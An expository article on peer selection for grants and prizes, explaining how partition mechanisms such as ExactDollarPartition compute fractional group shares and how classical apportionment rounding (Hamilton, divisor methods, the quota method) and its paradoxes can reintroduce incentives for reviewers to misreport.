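# Rounding fractional shares to whole numbers of winners without breaking incentives

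## How a selection mechanism produces fractional shares

In peer selection, n people review one another, and a fixed number k of them receive a grant, a prize or a slot in a conference programme. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of the field, lists telescope time, course grades, business loans and the papacy among the prizes. UKRI, the main British research funder, uses peer selection in its grant call *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026). Each team of applicants must review about eight of the other applications, and a team that misses the deadline without a good excuse is removed from the competition.

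Some peer selection mechanisms divide people into groups and calculate how many winners each group deserves. These shares are rarely whole numbers. For example, one group may deserve 1.4 places and another 1.45, so the mechanism has to round. A careless rounding rule can restore the incentive to misreport that the rest of the mechanism removed. Legislatures face the same rounding problem when they divide seats among states or parties, though states don't usually evaluate each other.

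### Why the top k scores are a bad guide

The obvious rule is to add up everyone's scores and take the k highest. Its trouble shows up with three people and one prize, which goes to whoever collects the most nominations, with a coin toss in case of a tie. Suppose the honest opinions are these (a slight variation on a case in Olckers and Walsh):

- a nominates b and c;
- b nominates c;
- c nominates b.

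Here b and c have two nominations each, so c wins half the time. If c doesn't nominate b, then b drops to one nomination and c wins for certain. But b has the same incentive not to nominate c. If neither nominates the other, they are back to a coin toss, and the data lacks two honest opinions.

The temptation is the same when people grade one another instead of nominating one another, and it is strongest near the cut-off. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2024) gives the example of authors whose papers are on the verge of acceptance, who may benefit from rating other papers below their honest estimate. Olckers and Walsh collect studies in which employees competing for a promotion lowered their coworkers' grades, and laboratory experiments in which participants who made art or labelled envelopes sabotaged one another for a prize. UKRI tells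 its applicants that tactically low scores are a common concern.

In peer selection, a mechanism is *strategyproof* if nobody can change their own chance of selection by changing their report. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) define this formally: person i's probability of selection must be the same under any two sets of reports that differ only in i's report. The probabilities must be equal because, if one report gave i a better chance than another, someone whose honest opinion was the report with the lower chance would gain by switching. Much of the literature calls such mechanisms *impartial*.

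The definition of strategyproofness has two limits. It concerns probabilities, so when a mechanism uses a lottery, a false report may still change who wins a particular draw, as long as the reporter's own chance of winning stays the same. It also assumes that people care only about their own selection. Someone who wants a friend to win still has a motive to lie. Someone who cares only about their own place has no reason to report carefully because, as Olckers and Walsh point out, they are indifferent between the truth and any other report.

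### Splitting the reviewers into groups

Drawing k names from a hat is strategyproof but ignores the reviews. The partition mechanism of Alon and colleagues uses them. Its simplest version splits the people into two groups, discards every report that a person makes about their own group, and picks the k/2 best from each group according to the other group's reports. People can therefore influence only who wins in the other group, where they are not candidates.

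With a fixed split, all the nominations might run between members of the same group, and the mechanism would discard every one of them. Avoiding this kind of failure requires chance. Alon and colleagues prove that any deterministic strategyproof mechanism that always selects exactly k of n people, with k smaller than n, will in some cases select only people with no nominations while somebody else has one. With a random split, the best version of the mechanism collects on average at least a quarter of the nominations held by the k most popular people, for any k, and this fraction approaches one as k grows. Some loss is inevitable for small k. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) states that when there is a single winner, no impartial lottery can guarantee more than half of the most popular person's nominations.

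The ESRC, the British funder of social science, uses this idea in its pilot Connect awards (ESRC, 2026). It puts applicants into two pools, has each pool review only the other, and splits the budget between the pools. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning peer review, still lists partition mechanisms among the defences for cases where the selectors are also candidates.

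The ESRC scheme fixes each pool's budget in advance, which prevents applicants from gaining grants for their own pool by marking down the other. If the money went instead to whichever pool had the higher scores, an applicant in the first pool could give low scores to everyone in the second. The applicant's rank within their own pool would stay the same, but that pool would receive more grants.

Randomly splitting applicants into groups, each with a fixed number of places, can also exclude strong applicants. If each group has one place and the two best applicants land in the same group, one of them loses out to a weaker applicant in another group. More generally, a random split will sometimes put many strong applicants in one group, and that group gets no extra places for them.

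### Letting the reviews set each group's share

Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof peer selection using randomization, partitioning, and apportionment*, proposed a mechanism called ExactDollarPartition that uses the reviews to set how many places each group gets. The "dollar" in the name comes from *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), which asks how partners can divide a sum of money when each one reports only on what the others deserve and no report affects the reporter's own portion. ExactDollarPartition applies this idea to dividing k indivisible places, called *seats*, among groups.

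1. Divide the n people into groups whose sizes differ by at most one.
2. Have each person grade m others, all of them outside the grader's own group.
3. Scale each reviewer's grades so that they add up to one point. Grades of 80 and 30 become about 0.727 and 0.273. If a reviewer submits nothing, or only zeros, give 1/m of a point to each person that reviewer was supposed to grade.
4. For each group j, add up all the points that its members received and divide by n. Call the result x_j.
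5. Multiply by the number of seats: s_j = k × x_j.

In symbols, with v_b(a) for the points that reviewer b gives to candidate a,

x_j = (1/n) × Σ v_b(a), summed over every a in group j and every b outside it.

The number s_j is the group's *share*, the number of seats it deserves, which may be fractional. Each of the n reviewers hands out exactly one point, so the x_j add up to one and the shares add up to k. The mechanism then turns each share into a whole number t_j and selects from each group the t_j members with the most points from outsiders.

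Sometimes the shares are already whole numbers and need no rounding. Aziz and colleagues describe 18 people in three groups of six, numbered in order, with six seats to fill. The first group gives all its points to the second, spread almost evenly but slightly favouring persons 7 and 8. The second and third groups give all of theirs to persons 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first group therefore receives 12 of the 18 points, the second receives 6 and the third none, so their shares are 4, 2 and 0 seats. The winners are 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8, the people the reviewers favoured. If each group had a fixed two seats, persons 13 and 14 would have won in place of 3 and 4 despite receiving no points.

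Reviewers cannot use their reviews to enlarge their own group's share. Whatever grades they write down, a reviewer in group j gives zero points to group j and one point in total to everybody else, so x_j depends only on what people outside the group report. The scaling in step 3 is essential because if the mechanism added up raw grades and divided the seats in proportion, a reviewer could give low grades throughout, which would shrink the other groups' totals and increase their own group's fraction. The default for missing reviews prevents a similar manipulation, since without it, submitting no review would amount to giving everybody zero.

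A person's rank within their group also depends only on outsiders. A reviewer could win a seat they would otherwise have missed only if they ranked higher or their group got more seats, and at this stage they can't influence either.

Reviewers can shift shares between groups other than their own. One point is worth k/n of a seat, so a reviewer who moves the whole point from one group to another lowers the first group's share by k/n and raises the second's by the same amount. This is the largest shift a single reviewer can cause, and with 130 applicants and 30 grants it comes to 0.23 of a seat. The shift is harmless as long as the shares stay fractional, because the reviewer belongs to neither group, but it becomes important once someone has to round the shares.

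A group cannot give points to itself, so it can never collect all of them. With ℓ groups of equal size, the largest possible share is k(1 − 1/ℓ). With four groups, for example, a group can get at most three quarters of the seats, even if every outsider thinks it has all the talent. The reviews can affect the shares only if there are at least three groups, because with two equal groups every point from one goes to the other and each gets k/2.

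A share also measures a group as a whole rather than its individual members. Aziz and colleagues concede that fixed seats can do better when one outstanding candidate is in the same group as the weakest ones. The outstanding candidate's points raise the group's share, but that candidate can fill only one seat, so the extra seats go to the weak candidates.

### Eight people, five seats

The worked example in Aziz and colleagues has n = 8 people, k = 5 seats and four groups of two: A and B, C and D, E and F, G and H. Each person grades two others on a scale from 0 to 100.

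| Reviewer | Group | Grades given | Points after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | D 0, H 100 | D 0, H 1 |
| B | 1 | C 80, E 30 | C 0.727, E 0.273 |
| C | 2 | A 83, G 42 | A 0.664, G 0.336 |
| D | 2 | B 77, F 50 | B 0.606, F 0.394 |
| E | 3 | D 65, G 65 | D 0.5, G 0.5 |
| F | 3 | B 56, H 98 | B 0.364, H 0.636 |
| G | 4 | A 29, F 62 | A 0.319, F 0.681 |
| H | 4 | C 75, E 29 | C 0.721, E 0.279 |

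H's grade of 75 for C becomes 0.721 of a point, but E's grade of 65 for G becomes only 0.5. Scaling keeps each reviewer's relative judgements but removes differences in how generous reviewers were overall.

Group 4 receives 0.336 and 0.5 points for G and 1 and 0.636 points for H, about 2.472 in total. Dividing by eight gives x_4 = 0.309, and multiplying that by five gives a share of 1.545. The other groups' shares are calculated the same way.

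| Group | Points per member | Group total | Share | Share rounded down | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.983, B 0.970 | 1.953 | 1.220 | 1 | 0.220 |
| 2 | C 1.448, D 0.500 | 1.948 | 1.218 | 1 | 0.218 |
| 3 | E 0.552, F 1.075 | 1.627 | 1.017 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 4 | G 0.836, H 1.636 | 2.472 | 1.545 | 1 | 0.545 |

The shares (1.220, 1.218, 1.017, 1.545) add up to five. To see the protection at work, suppose that G gives the entire point to A and nothing to F. Group 1 rises to 1.646 and group 3 falls to 0.591. Group 4 stays at 1.545. (The effect on the other two is so large because in a body of eight people with five seats, one reviewer's point is worth 0.625 of a seat.)

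Elsewhere in the paper, Aziz and colleagues assume that every group has at least k members, so that no group can deserve more winners than it has people. The example breaks this assumption because its groups have two members and k is five. This causes no problem here, since no share is above two.

### What the rounding has to achieve

Every group in the example deserves at least one seat, so the four group leaders, A, C, F and H, each get one. The fifth seat will go to one of the groups' runners-up, B, D, E or G.

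Some vocabulary helps at this point. The fractional part of a share is its *residue*, so group 4 has a residue of 0.545. The seats still empty after every share has gone down to the whole number below it are the *residual seats*, and their number equals the sum of the residues, which in this case is one. An allocation satisfies *quota* if every group gets its share rounded down or rounded up and never anything else. (Papers on apportionment often use "quota" for the share itself, which is a different thing.)

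A good rounding rule must fill exactly k seats, keep every group close to its share, and preserve the incentives.

In the example, rounding each share to the nearest whole number gives 1, 1, 1 and 2, which fills all five seats, but this doesn't work in general. Four groups with shares of 1.25 would get one seat each and leave the fifth empty, while rounding all of them up would produce eight winners. Some mechanisms let the number of winners vary. Credible Subset, by Kurokawa and co-authors, is strategyproof because it sometimes selects nobody. According to Aziz and colleagues, with 30 seats and seven reviews per person, the chance of an empty result can be as high as 7/37, or about 19 percent. A funder with a fixed budget will probably not want to take that risk.

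The point of computing shares is to give each group a number of seats close to its share. The natural way to make this precise is quota, which requires each group's allocation to be less than one seat away from its share. Without further assumptions about the residues, no whole-number allocation can guarantee a stricter bound.

G wins if and only if group 4 gets its second seat. G cannot change group 4's share of 1.545, but G can change the residues of the other groups, as the switch from F to A did. If the rounding rule decides whether group 4 gets that seat by comparing its residue with theirs, G's review affects G's own chances, which the shares were designed to prevent.

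One way to avoid the comparison is a *rounding lottery*, which chooses at random which groups to round up. It always fills exactly k seats and gives each group its exact share on average. The original partition mechanism by Alon and colleagues already uses a small lottery to choose which groups get an extra seat when k does not divide evenly among them. That case is easy because the shares are all equal and no review affects them. With unequal shares, the odds must be unequal too. In the eight-person example, a rounding lottery must give the fifth seat to group 4 with probability 0.545, to group 1 with 0.220, to group 2 with 0.218 and to group 3 with 0.017. So G is the most likely fifth winner because of H, even though B has more points than G (0.970 against 0.836).

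Tossing a separate biased coin for each group would also get these averages right, but it would not guarantee the total. In the example, four independent coins with those odds would round up exactly one group about 48 percent of the time. They would leave the fifth seat empty about 27 percent of the time and create at least one extra seat about 24 percent of the time. The draws for different groups therefore have to depend on each other, so that the right number of groups is always rounded up.

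## Classical apportionment methods and their paradoxes

Congress has had to round shares since the 1790s, because the US Constitution requires seats in the House of Representatives to follow the populations of the states. If state i has p_i of the country's P inhabitants and the house has k seats, its share is

s_i = k × p_i / P.

In ExactDollarPartition, a group's fraction of all the points replaces p_i / P. The rounding problem is otherwise the same, so the results from two centuries of debate over apportioning the House also apply. Each classical method has an embarrassing flaw, and it has been proved that no deterministic method can satisfy both of two particular desirable properties.

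### Hamilton's method

Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, proposed the most direct solution.

1. Give each group its share rounded down.
2. Rank the groups by residue.
3. Hand out the residual seats, one each, from the top of the ranking.

Congress passed a bill using this method in 1792, but George Washington vetoed it, and Congress did not adopt the method until 1850 (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, 2022).

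In the eight-person example, Hamilton's method gives the fifth seat to group 4, whose residue of 0.545 is the largest. (This is the comparison of residues that a reviewer can exploit, as the next section explains.)

The method satisfies quota by construction. It also minimizes the sum of squared differences between the shares and the whole numbers assigned. Rounding down a share with residue r produces a squared error of r², and rounding it up produces (1 − r)², which is larger by 1 − 2r. The number of groups to round up is fixed, so rounding up those with the largest r minimizes the total error.

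### Divisor methods

Hamilton's method sets the number of people per seat at P/k and then assigns any leftover seats, whereas a divisor method adjusts that number until no seats are left over.

1. Choose a divisor x, the number of people that one seat should represent.
2. Divide each population by x.
3. Round each quotient with a fixed rule.
4. If the total is below k, lower x and try again. If it is above k, raise x.

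The methods differ only in where they place the rounding point between each whole number a and the next. A quotient between the two rounds down to a if it is below that point and up to a + 1 if it is above.

| Method | Rounding point between a and a + 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | a | 1 | 9 |
| Huntington–Hill | √(a(a + 1)) | 1.414 | 9.487 |
| Webster | a + ½ | 1.5 | 9.5 |
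| Jefferson | a + 1 | 2 | 10 |

Jefferson's method rounds every quotient down, Adams's rounds every quotient up, and Webster's rounds to the nearest whole number. Jefferson's method is common in European elections, where it is called the d'Hondt method. The Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses today, rounds at the geometric mean of the two neighbouring whole numbers.

A divisor method can equivalently hand out seats one at a time. Every group starts with no seats, and each new seat goes to the group i with the largest p_i / d(a_i), where a_i is the number of seats it already has and d(a) is the rounding point between a and a + 1. Under Adams and Huntington–Hill, d(0) is zero, so every group gets a first seat before any group gets a second.

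### One set of shares, five answers

Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, give an example with six states, a total population of 100,000 and 36 seats.

| Group | Population | Share | Hamilton | Jefferson | Webster | Huntington–Hill | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27,744 | 9.988 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 25,178 | 9.064 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 19,951 | 7.182 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
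| D | 14,610 | 5.260 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 9,225 | 3.321 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 3,292 | 1.185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under Hamilton's method, rounding down uses 34 seats. The two residual seats go to A, with a residue of 0.988, and E, with 0.321.

Jefferson's method also starts at 34 seats if the divisor is 100,000/36, or about 2,778. Lowering the divisor to 2,520 turns the quotients into 11.01, 9.99, 7.92, 5.80, 3.66 and 1.31. Rounding these down gives 36 seats, and both additional seats go to A.

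Under Webster's method, the initial divisor gives 35 seats. C gets the last seat because, at a divisor of 2,658, its quotient is 7.506, just above its rounding point, while D's is 5.497, just below.

All five methods agree about 35 of the 36 seats, but each gives the remaining one to a different group.

Jefferson's result violates quota, because A deserves 9.988 seats and gets 11. This happens because lowering the divisor raises every quotient by the same percentage. Going from 2,778 to 2,520 adds about 10 percent, which is more than a whole seat for A but only 0.12 of a seat for F. Jefferson's method therefore tends to favour large groups, while Adams's method, which has to raise the divisor, tends to favour small ones.

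Jefferson's method never gives a group less than its share rounded down, and Adams's never gives a group more than its share rounded up, so each meets one of the two quota bounds. Balinski and Young also show that if a divisor method gives one group more than its share rounded up, it gives no other group less than its share rounded down.

To choose among the divisor methods, Edward Huntington, a Harvard mathematician, asked whether moving a seat from one state to another would reduce the inequality between them. The answer depends on how one measures inequality. Using the difference in seats per person leads to Webster's method. Huntington preferred relative differences, which lead to the method that bears his name. Congress adopted his method in 1941.

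Balinski and Young think this was a mistake. They applied the methods to 19 US censuses and compared seats per person within each pair of states. The smaller state had more in 77.2 percent of pairs under Adams, 54.4 percent under Huntington–Hill, 51.3 percent under Webster and 24.7 percent under Jefferson. Webster's method is the least biased on this measure.

### The Alabama paradox

Hamilton's method satisfies quota, minimises the error and is easy to explain. Its first problem appears when the house grows. Suppose three states, A, B and C, have populations of 6, 6 and 2.

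| House size | Share of A and of B | Share of C | Seats for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.286 each | 1.429 | 4, 4 and 2 |
| 11 | 4.714 each | 1.571 | 5, 5 and 1 |

With ten seats, C has the largest residue and gets the one residual seat. An eleventh seat adds 0.429 each to the shares of A and B but only 0.143 to that of C, so C now has the smallest residue. A and B take the two residual seats, and C falls from two seats to one even though the house is larger.

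The Alabama paradox takes its name from a calculation after the 1880 census, when the chief clerk of the Census Office used Hamilton's method to apportion seats for every house size from 275 to 350. Alabama would have had eight seats in a house of 299 but seven in a house of 300. According to figures from the University of Kentucky, its share rose from 7.646 to 7.671 between the two sizes. The share of Illinois, which had more than twice as many people, rose from 18.640 to 18.702, and that of Texas from 9.640 to 9.672. The fractional parts for Illinois and Texas were smaller than Alabama's at 299 seats and larger at 300, so each state gained a seat, one from the increase in house size and one from Alabama.

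The same thing happened to Colorado and Maine in calculations after the 1900 census. *Apportionment Schemes and the Quota Method* (Balinski and Young, 1977) quotes a congressman who complained in 1901 about "this atrocity" that mathematicians had chosen to call a paradox. House monotonicity, the requirement that adding a seat to the house never reduces any state's seats, rules out this paradox.

Divisor methods are house monotone because they can assign seats one at a time. Adding a seat to the house extends the same sequence by one step, so no one loses a seat.

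### The population paradox

Keeping the size of the house fixed avoids the Alabama paradox, and Congress has long kept it at 435 seats. But as Young points out in a later article, Hamilton's method can also produce paradoxical results when the house size stays the same and the populations change. The standard example is Virginia and Maine in a house of 386 seats.

| State | Population in 1900 | Growth in the next year | Share before | Share after | Seats before | Seats after |
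|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1,854,184 | 19,767 | 9.599 | 9.509 | 10 | 9 |
| Maine | 694,466 | 4,649 | 3.595 | 3.548 | 3 | 4 |

Virginia's population grew by 1.07 percent and Maine's by 0.67 percent, yet Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine. Both states' shares of the seats fell because the national population grew faster, by about 2 percent. Virginia's share fell by 0.090 seats and Maine's by only 0.048, because a given percentage of a larger state's share is more seats. This reversed the order of their fractional remainders, which had been only 0.004 apart.

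There are two versions of the property that rules out such cases. Population monotonicity, as Gölz and colleagues define it, forbids a transfer from a state whose population has grown or stayed the same to a state whose population has shrunk or stayed the same. Virginia and Maine both grew, so their case violates only the stricter, relative version, which forbids a transfer from one state to another that has grown no faster. (Hamilton's method fails the weaker version as well, as an example below will show.)

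Divisor methods satisfy both versions. To prove this, suppose state i has grown at least as fast as state j, and compare the old divisor with the new one.

- If the divisor has grown no faster than i's population, i's quotient has not fallen, so i does not lose a seat.
- If the divisor has grown faster than i's population, it has also grown faster than j's. Then j's quotient has fallen, so j does not gain a seat.

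Either way, no seat moves from i to j. (This ignores exact ties.)

Balinski and Young also prove the converse, that a method satisfying the relative version for every population and house size must be a divisor method. Their proof assumes that the names of the states don't matter, that multiplying all populations by the same number doesn't change the result, and that whole-number shares are left unchanged. It also uses a continuity condition to deal with ties.

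### New York's missing 89 residents

The 2020 census counted 20,215,751 people in New York, out of 331,108,434 in the country. This gave the state a share of 26.56 House seats. It received 26, one fewer than before. According to Gölz and colleagues, New York would have kept its 27th seat if the census had counted 89 more residents there.

New York's share was 26.56, above the Huntington–Hill rounding point of 26.495, but the state received 26 seats because the method rounds quotients rather than shares. Rounding the shares would have produced too many seats, so the divisor had to rise above the national average population per seat, and this pushed New York's quotient just below the rounding point.

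Gölz and colleagues cite projections that New York would have kept the seat without distortions in census response rates. Massachusetts and Utah sued over similar circumstances after the 1990 and 2000 censuses.

A better rounding point would not remove the problem, because any deterministic method has to jump from 26 to 27 seats somewhere, and a state close to the jump can gain or lose a whole seat through a tiny error. Under a rounding lottery, the 89 residents would change New York's expected number of seats by only about 0.0001. A deterministic method can also be unfair over time. If populations never change, a state with a share of 1.5 seats may get one seat at every apportionment, which is only two thirds of its share.

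### The quota method

Hamilton's method satisfies quota but can take a seat away from a group when the house grows. The divisor methods avoid this problem but can violate quota. Balinski and Young's *quota method* avoids both problems by handing out seats one at a time, like Jefferson's method, but excluding any group that would exceed its share rounded up.

1. Start with no seats.
2. To fill seat number h, calculate every group's share in a house of h seats. A group is eligible if it currently has fewer seats than this share.
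3. Give the seat to the eligible group with the largest p_i / (a_i + 1).
4. Repeat until the house is full.

In the example with six groups and 36 seats, the first 35 seats go as they do under Jefferson's method, which leaves A with ten. Jefferson's method would also give A the last seat, but A's share is only 9.988, so it is not eligible for an eleventh. The seat goes to B, which has nine seats and a share of 9.064. B is the only group that did not win this seat under any of the methods discussed so far.

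The quota method is house monotone because it never removes a seat once it is assigned. Its eligibility rule prevents any group from getting too many seats. No group gets too few either, though this is less obvious.

Suppose that in a house of k seats some group L is at least one full seat below its share. Then some other groups are above theirs. Of these, let M be the group that received a seat most recently, and let m be the number of that seat.

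L was eligible for seat k and had a stronger claim to it than M, so M didn't get seat k and m is smaller than k. Every seat after m went to a group that ended up with no more than its share. These groups also had stronger claims than M to seat m, but M got it, so none of them was eligible. Each therefore already had at least its full share in a house of m seats.

Between m and k, then, each of these groups gained no more seats than its share grew, and together they gained all k − m seats. Their shares must therefore have grown by at least k − m in total. This is impossible, because all the shares together grew by k − m and part of that growth belongs to M. So no group can fall that far behind.

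The quota method is not population monotone. In an example adapted from Balinski and Young, four states with populations of 501, 394, 156 and 149 share 13 seats, and the quota method gives them 6, 5, 1 and 1. If the second state grows to 400 while the others stay the same, the result becomes 6, 4, 2 and 1, so the second state loses a seat to the third even though only the second has grown.

This happens because the twelfth seat goes to a different state. Before the change, the first state has five seats and a share of 5.01 in a house of 12, so it is eligible for the twelfth seat and takes it. After the change, its share is 4.99, so it is not eligible and the third state takes that seat. The first state then takes the thirteenth seat ahead of the second state.

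In 1977, Balinski and Young still defended the quota method against critics. They conceded that it rounds up large states more often than small ones, but called this unavoidable. By 1980 they no longer recommended it, and the American Mathematical Society gives the population paradox as the reason. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* describes the quota method as notoriously biased against small parties. Frege's own system contains an apportionment method that is less biased against them, but with more than three candidates it guarantees only upper quota, not lower quota. It isn't population monotone either.

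### The Balinski–Young impossibility

Balinski and Young proved that every method that satisfies quota, not just the quota method, violates population monotonicity if there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states. Their proof compares two sets of shares, and the following numbers work for four states and seven seats.

| State | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|
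| 1 | 5.010 | 3.990 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.995 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.657 | 0.510 |

Before the change, state 1 must get at least five seats to satisfy quota. That leaves at most two seats for the other three states, so state 4, the smallest, gets none.

After the change, under the quota rule, state 1 can get at most four seats and state 2 at most two. That leaves at least one seat for states 3 and 4, and state 4 must get one because it is now the larger of the two.

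State 1 has lost a seat and state 4 has gained one, even though state 1 went from 7.63 to 7.82 times as large as state 4. This violates relative population monotonicity.

The proof twice assumes *order preservation*, which means that a smaller state cannot have more seats than a larger one. This seems hard to object to for a single deterministic method, and Balinski and Young derive it from population monotonicity and the condition that names don't matter.

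Requiring methods to be order-preserving is a serious restriction if one wants to choose a method by lottery. If there is only one seat, an order-preserving method has to give it to the largest state, so a lottery over such methods can never give a smaller state its fair chance. A fair lottery must therefore include some methods that favour smaller states. The original theorem leaves open whether methods of this kind could satisfy both quota and population monotonicity.

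### Five states without order preservation

Gölz and colleagues closed this gap with a proof that assumes only the two properties. It uses five states, ten seats and three population profiles.

| Profile | Populations of states 1 to 5 | Shares of states 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 824, 44, 44, 44, 44 | 8.24, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 |
| B | 824, 44, 44, 44, 222 | 6.99, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 1.88 |
| C | 824, 1, 1, 44, 44 | 9.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.48, 0.48 |

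In profile A, quota gives state 1 either eight or nine seats. Both choices lead to trouble.

Suppose state 1 gets nine seats in profile A. One seat is left for the four small states, and we can number them so that state 5 gets it. In profile B, state 5 has grown to 222 people and the other populations are unchanged. Under quota, state 1 can get at most seven seats and state 5 at most two, so at least one of the ten seats must go to state 2, 3 or 4. That state had no seat in profile A. This violates population monotonicity, because that state has gained a seat and state 1 has lost at least two, although neither population has changed.

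Suppose instead that state 1 gets eight seats. Then two small states, which we can number 4 and 5, get one seat each. In profile C, states 2 and 3 have shrunk to one person each. State 1 now has a share of 9.02 and must get at least nine seats, so at most one is left for everyone else. State 4 or state 5 loses its seat while state 1 gains one, and again neither state's population has changed.

The small states can be numbered after the method has allocated the seats, even if the method treats them differently. For example, if state 2 gets the leftover seat in the ninth-seat case, we use a version of profile B in which state 2 grows. This works because the argument requires only that the method satisfy quota on the second profile.

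Under Hamilton's method, state 1 gets eight seats in profile A because its residue of 0.24 is smaller than the others' 0.44. In profile C it gets nine, and the extra seat comes from a state whose population hasn't changed. Hamilton's method therefore violates even the weaker version of population monotonicity, with the house size fixed.

Webster's method gives state 1 nine seats, and a tie-break decides which small state gets the tenth. If state 5 gets it, then in profile B the method gives eight seats to state 1 and two to state 5. No unchanged state gains a seat, so there is no paradox. But state 1's eight seats violate quota, because its share is 6.99.

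### Four states, if the house can change size

With three states, Webster's method satisfies both quota and population monotonicity. Gölz and colleagues ruled out satisfying both with five states, which left four as the open case. Varshney (2026) proved in August 2026 that no deterministic method satisfies both with four states when population monotonicity applies across houses of different sizes. Varshney used ChatGPT 5.6-Sol to work on the proof and the writing.

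Every step of the proof relies on the fact that, under population monotonicity, a seat cannot move between two states whose populations are both unchanged. The proof starts with three seats and four states with populations of 1, 1, 1 and 6. State 4, the largest, gets two seats, and one of the small states, labeled state 1, gets the third.

Now let state 4's population grow to 9 and the house to eight seats. The shares are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 6, so two of the small states get a seat. State 1 must be one of them, since otherwise it would lose its seat to state 2 even though neither state's population changed. The other seat goes to state 2 or state 3. If state 3 has the population of 9 instead, the other seat goes to state 2 or state 4, and if state 2 has it, to state 3 or state 4.

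Further profiles with five and ten seats show that these three choices constrain one another. For example, state 3 cannot beat state 2 in the first choice if state 2 beats state 4 in the second. A profile with populations of 2, 1, 6 and 9 and ten seats shows why. The shares are 1.11, 0.56, 3.33 and 5, so state 4 gets five seats and there is one residual seat to assign among the other three.

- State 2 cannot have the residual seat. When it lost to state 3, it had no seats and state 4 had six. State 4 now has five, and neither of their populations has changed.
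- State 2 must have the residual seat. With populations of 2, 1, 6 and 1 and five seats, either state 2 or state 4 gets the last seat, and it has to be state 2 because state 2 beat state 4 before. Going from there to the ten-seat profile changes only state 4's population. If state 2 ended up with nothing, its seat would have gone to state 1 or state 3.

Five similar arguments complete the set of connections:

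- state 2 beats state 3 exactly when it beats state 4;
- state 2 beats state 4 exactly when state 3 beats state 4;
- state 2 beats state 3 exactly when state 4 beats state 3.

The first two together mean that state 2 beats state 3 exactly when state 3 beats state 4. The third means the opposite. So no method can make all three choices consistently.

The proof compares houses of 3, 5, 8 and 10 seats, so it does not settle whether a method for four states could satisfy both properties in a house of fixed size without assuming order preservation or similar conditions. For five states, no method can, even without those conditions, since all three profiles of Gölz and colleagues have ten seats. Varshney's profiles also allow states to receive no seats, so the result doesn't directly cover systems that guarantee every state at least one.

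### Choosing what to give up

Balinski and Young would give up quota because, they argue, it is too strict for large states and too lenient for small ones. One seat more or less hardly matters to a state that deserves 26, but it can double the representation of a state that deserves one and a half. Taking a seat from a small state to bring a large one back within quota may therefore make representation less equal. They also found that Webster's method very rarely violates quota in practice.

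A body that insists on quota can still have house monotonicity, but then it has to accept the population paradox.

| Method | Quota | House monotonicity | Population monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Yes | No | No |
| Jefferson | Lower half only | Yes | Yes |
| Webster | Only guaranteed for up to three groups | Yes | Yes |
| Huntington–Hill | Only guaranteed for two groups | Yes | Yes |
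| Adams | Upper half only | Yes | Yes |
| Quota method | Yes | Yes | No |

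## Why deterministic rounding gives reviewers a reason to misreport

Thirty researchers, in three groups of ten, review one another for three grants. Their reviews give the groups shares of 1.40, 1.45 and 0.15 grants. Rounding down gives one grant each to groups 1 and 2 and leaves one over. Hamilton's method gives the remaining grant to group 2 because its share has the largest fractional part, and Webster's and Jefferson's methods also give it to group 2. The winners are the top person in group 1 and the top two in group 2, as ranked by people outside each group.

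The runner-up in group 1 narrowly misses a seat. Suppose this person believes that someone in group 2 deserves their whole point, which is worth k/n = 3/30, or 0.1 of a seat. If the runner-up gives the point to someone in group 3 instead, the result changes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the honest review | 1.40 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Seats | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share with the false review | 1.40 | 1.35 | 0.25 |
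| Seats | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three methods now give the spare seat to group 1, and the runner-up gets a grant. Moving just over half of the point would have been enough.

Group 1's share was 1.40 throughout, so the calculation of the shares worked as intended. The incentive to misreport came from comparing that share with the others. Hamilton's method makes this comparison directly when it ranks the residues, and divisor methods make it indirectly, because the divisor that fills exactly k seats depends on every group's share.

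The Adams and Huntington–Hill methods give reviewers no reason to misreport in this example, but only because they give every group a first seat, which uses up all three seats. With sixty people in three groups of twenty and six seats, a point is again worth 0.1 of a seat. If the shares are 2.45, 2.50 and 1.05, all five methods give the last seat to group 2. If a reviewer in group 1 moves a point from group 2 to group 3, all five give that seat to group 1 instead.

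In practice, the runner-up would have to guess the residues, and a wrong guess can backfire. If the honest shares were 1.40, 1.25 and 0.35, Hamilton's method would give the spare seat to group 1, but the same false review would give it to group 3. Still, strategyproofness, as Alon and colleagues define it, must hold even when a reviewer knows everyone else's reports. Reviewers near the cut-off may also know their field well enough to guess which group is the closest rival.

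### Each group's seats can depend only on its own share

Aziz and colleagues (2019) prove that under any strategyproof deterministic rounding rule, the number of seats a group gets depends only on its own share. A cleverer comparison between the groups would therefore not remove the incentive to misreport. They assume that the rule uses only the shares, not the individual reviews behind them.

Suppose group 1 has the same share in two situations that differ only in how the other groups divide the rest, but a rule gives group 1 a different number of seats in each.

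1. Go from one situation to the other in small steps, each moving a sliver of a seat between two of the other groups. Make every step small enough for a single reviewer to cause.
2. At some step, the number of seats for group 1 must change, say from one to two.
3. The rule doesn't know whose review caused that step, so it must respond in the same way if the reviewer is the runner-up in group 1.
4. The runner-up therefore wins a seat by changing their review, and the rule is not strategyproof.

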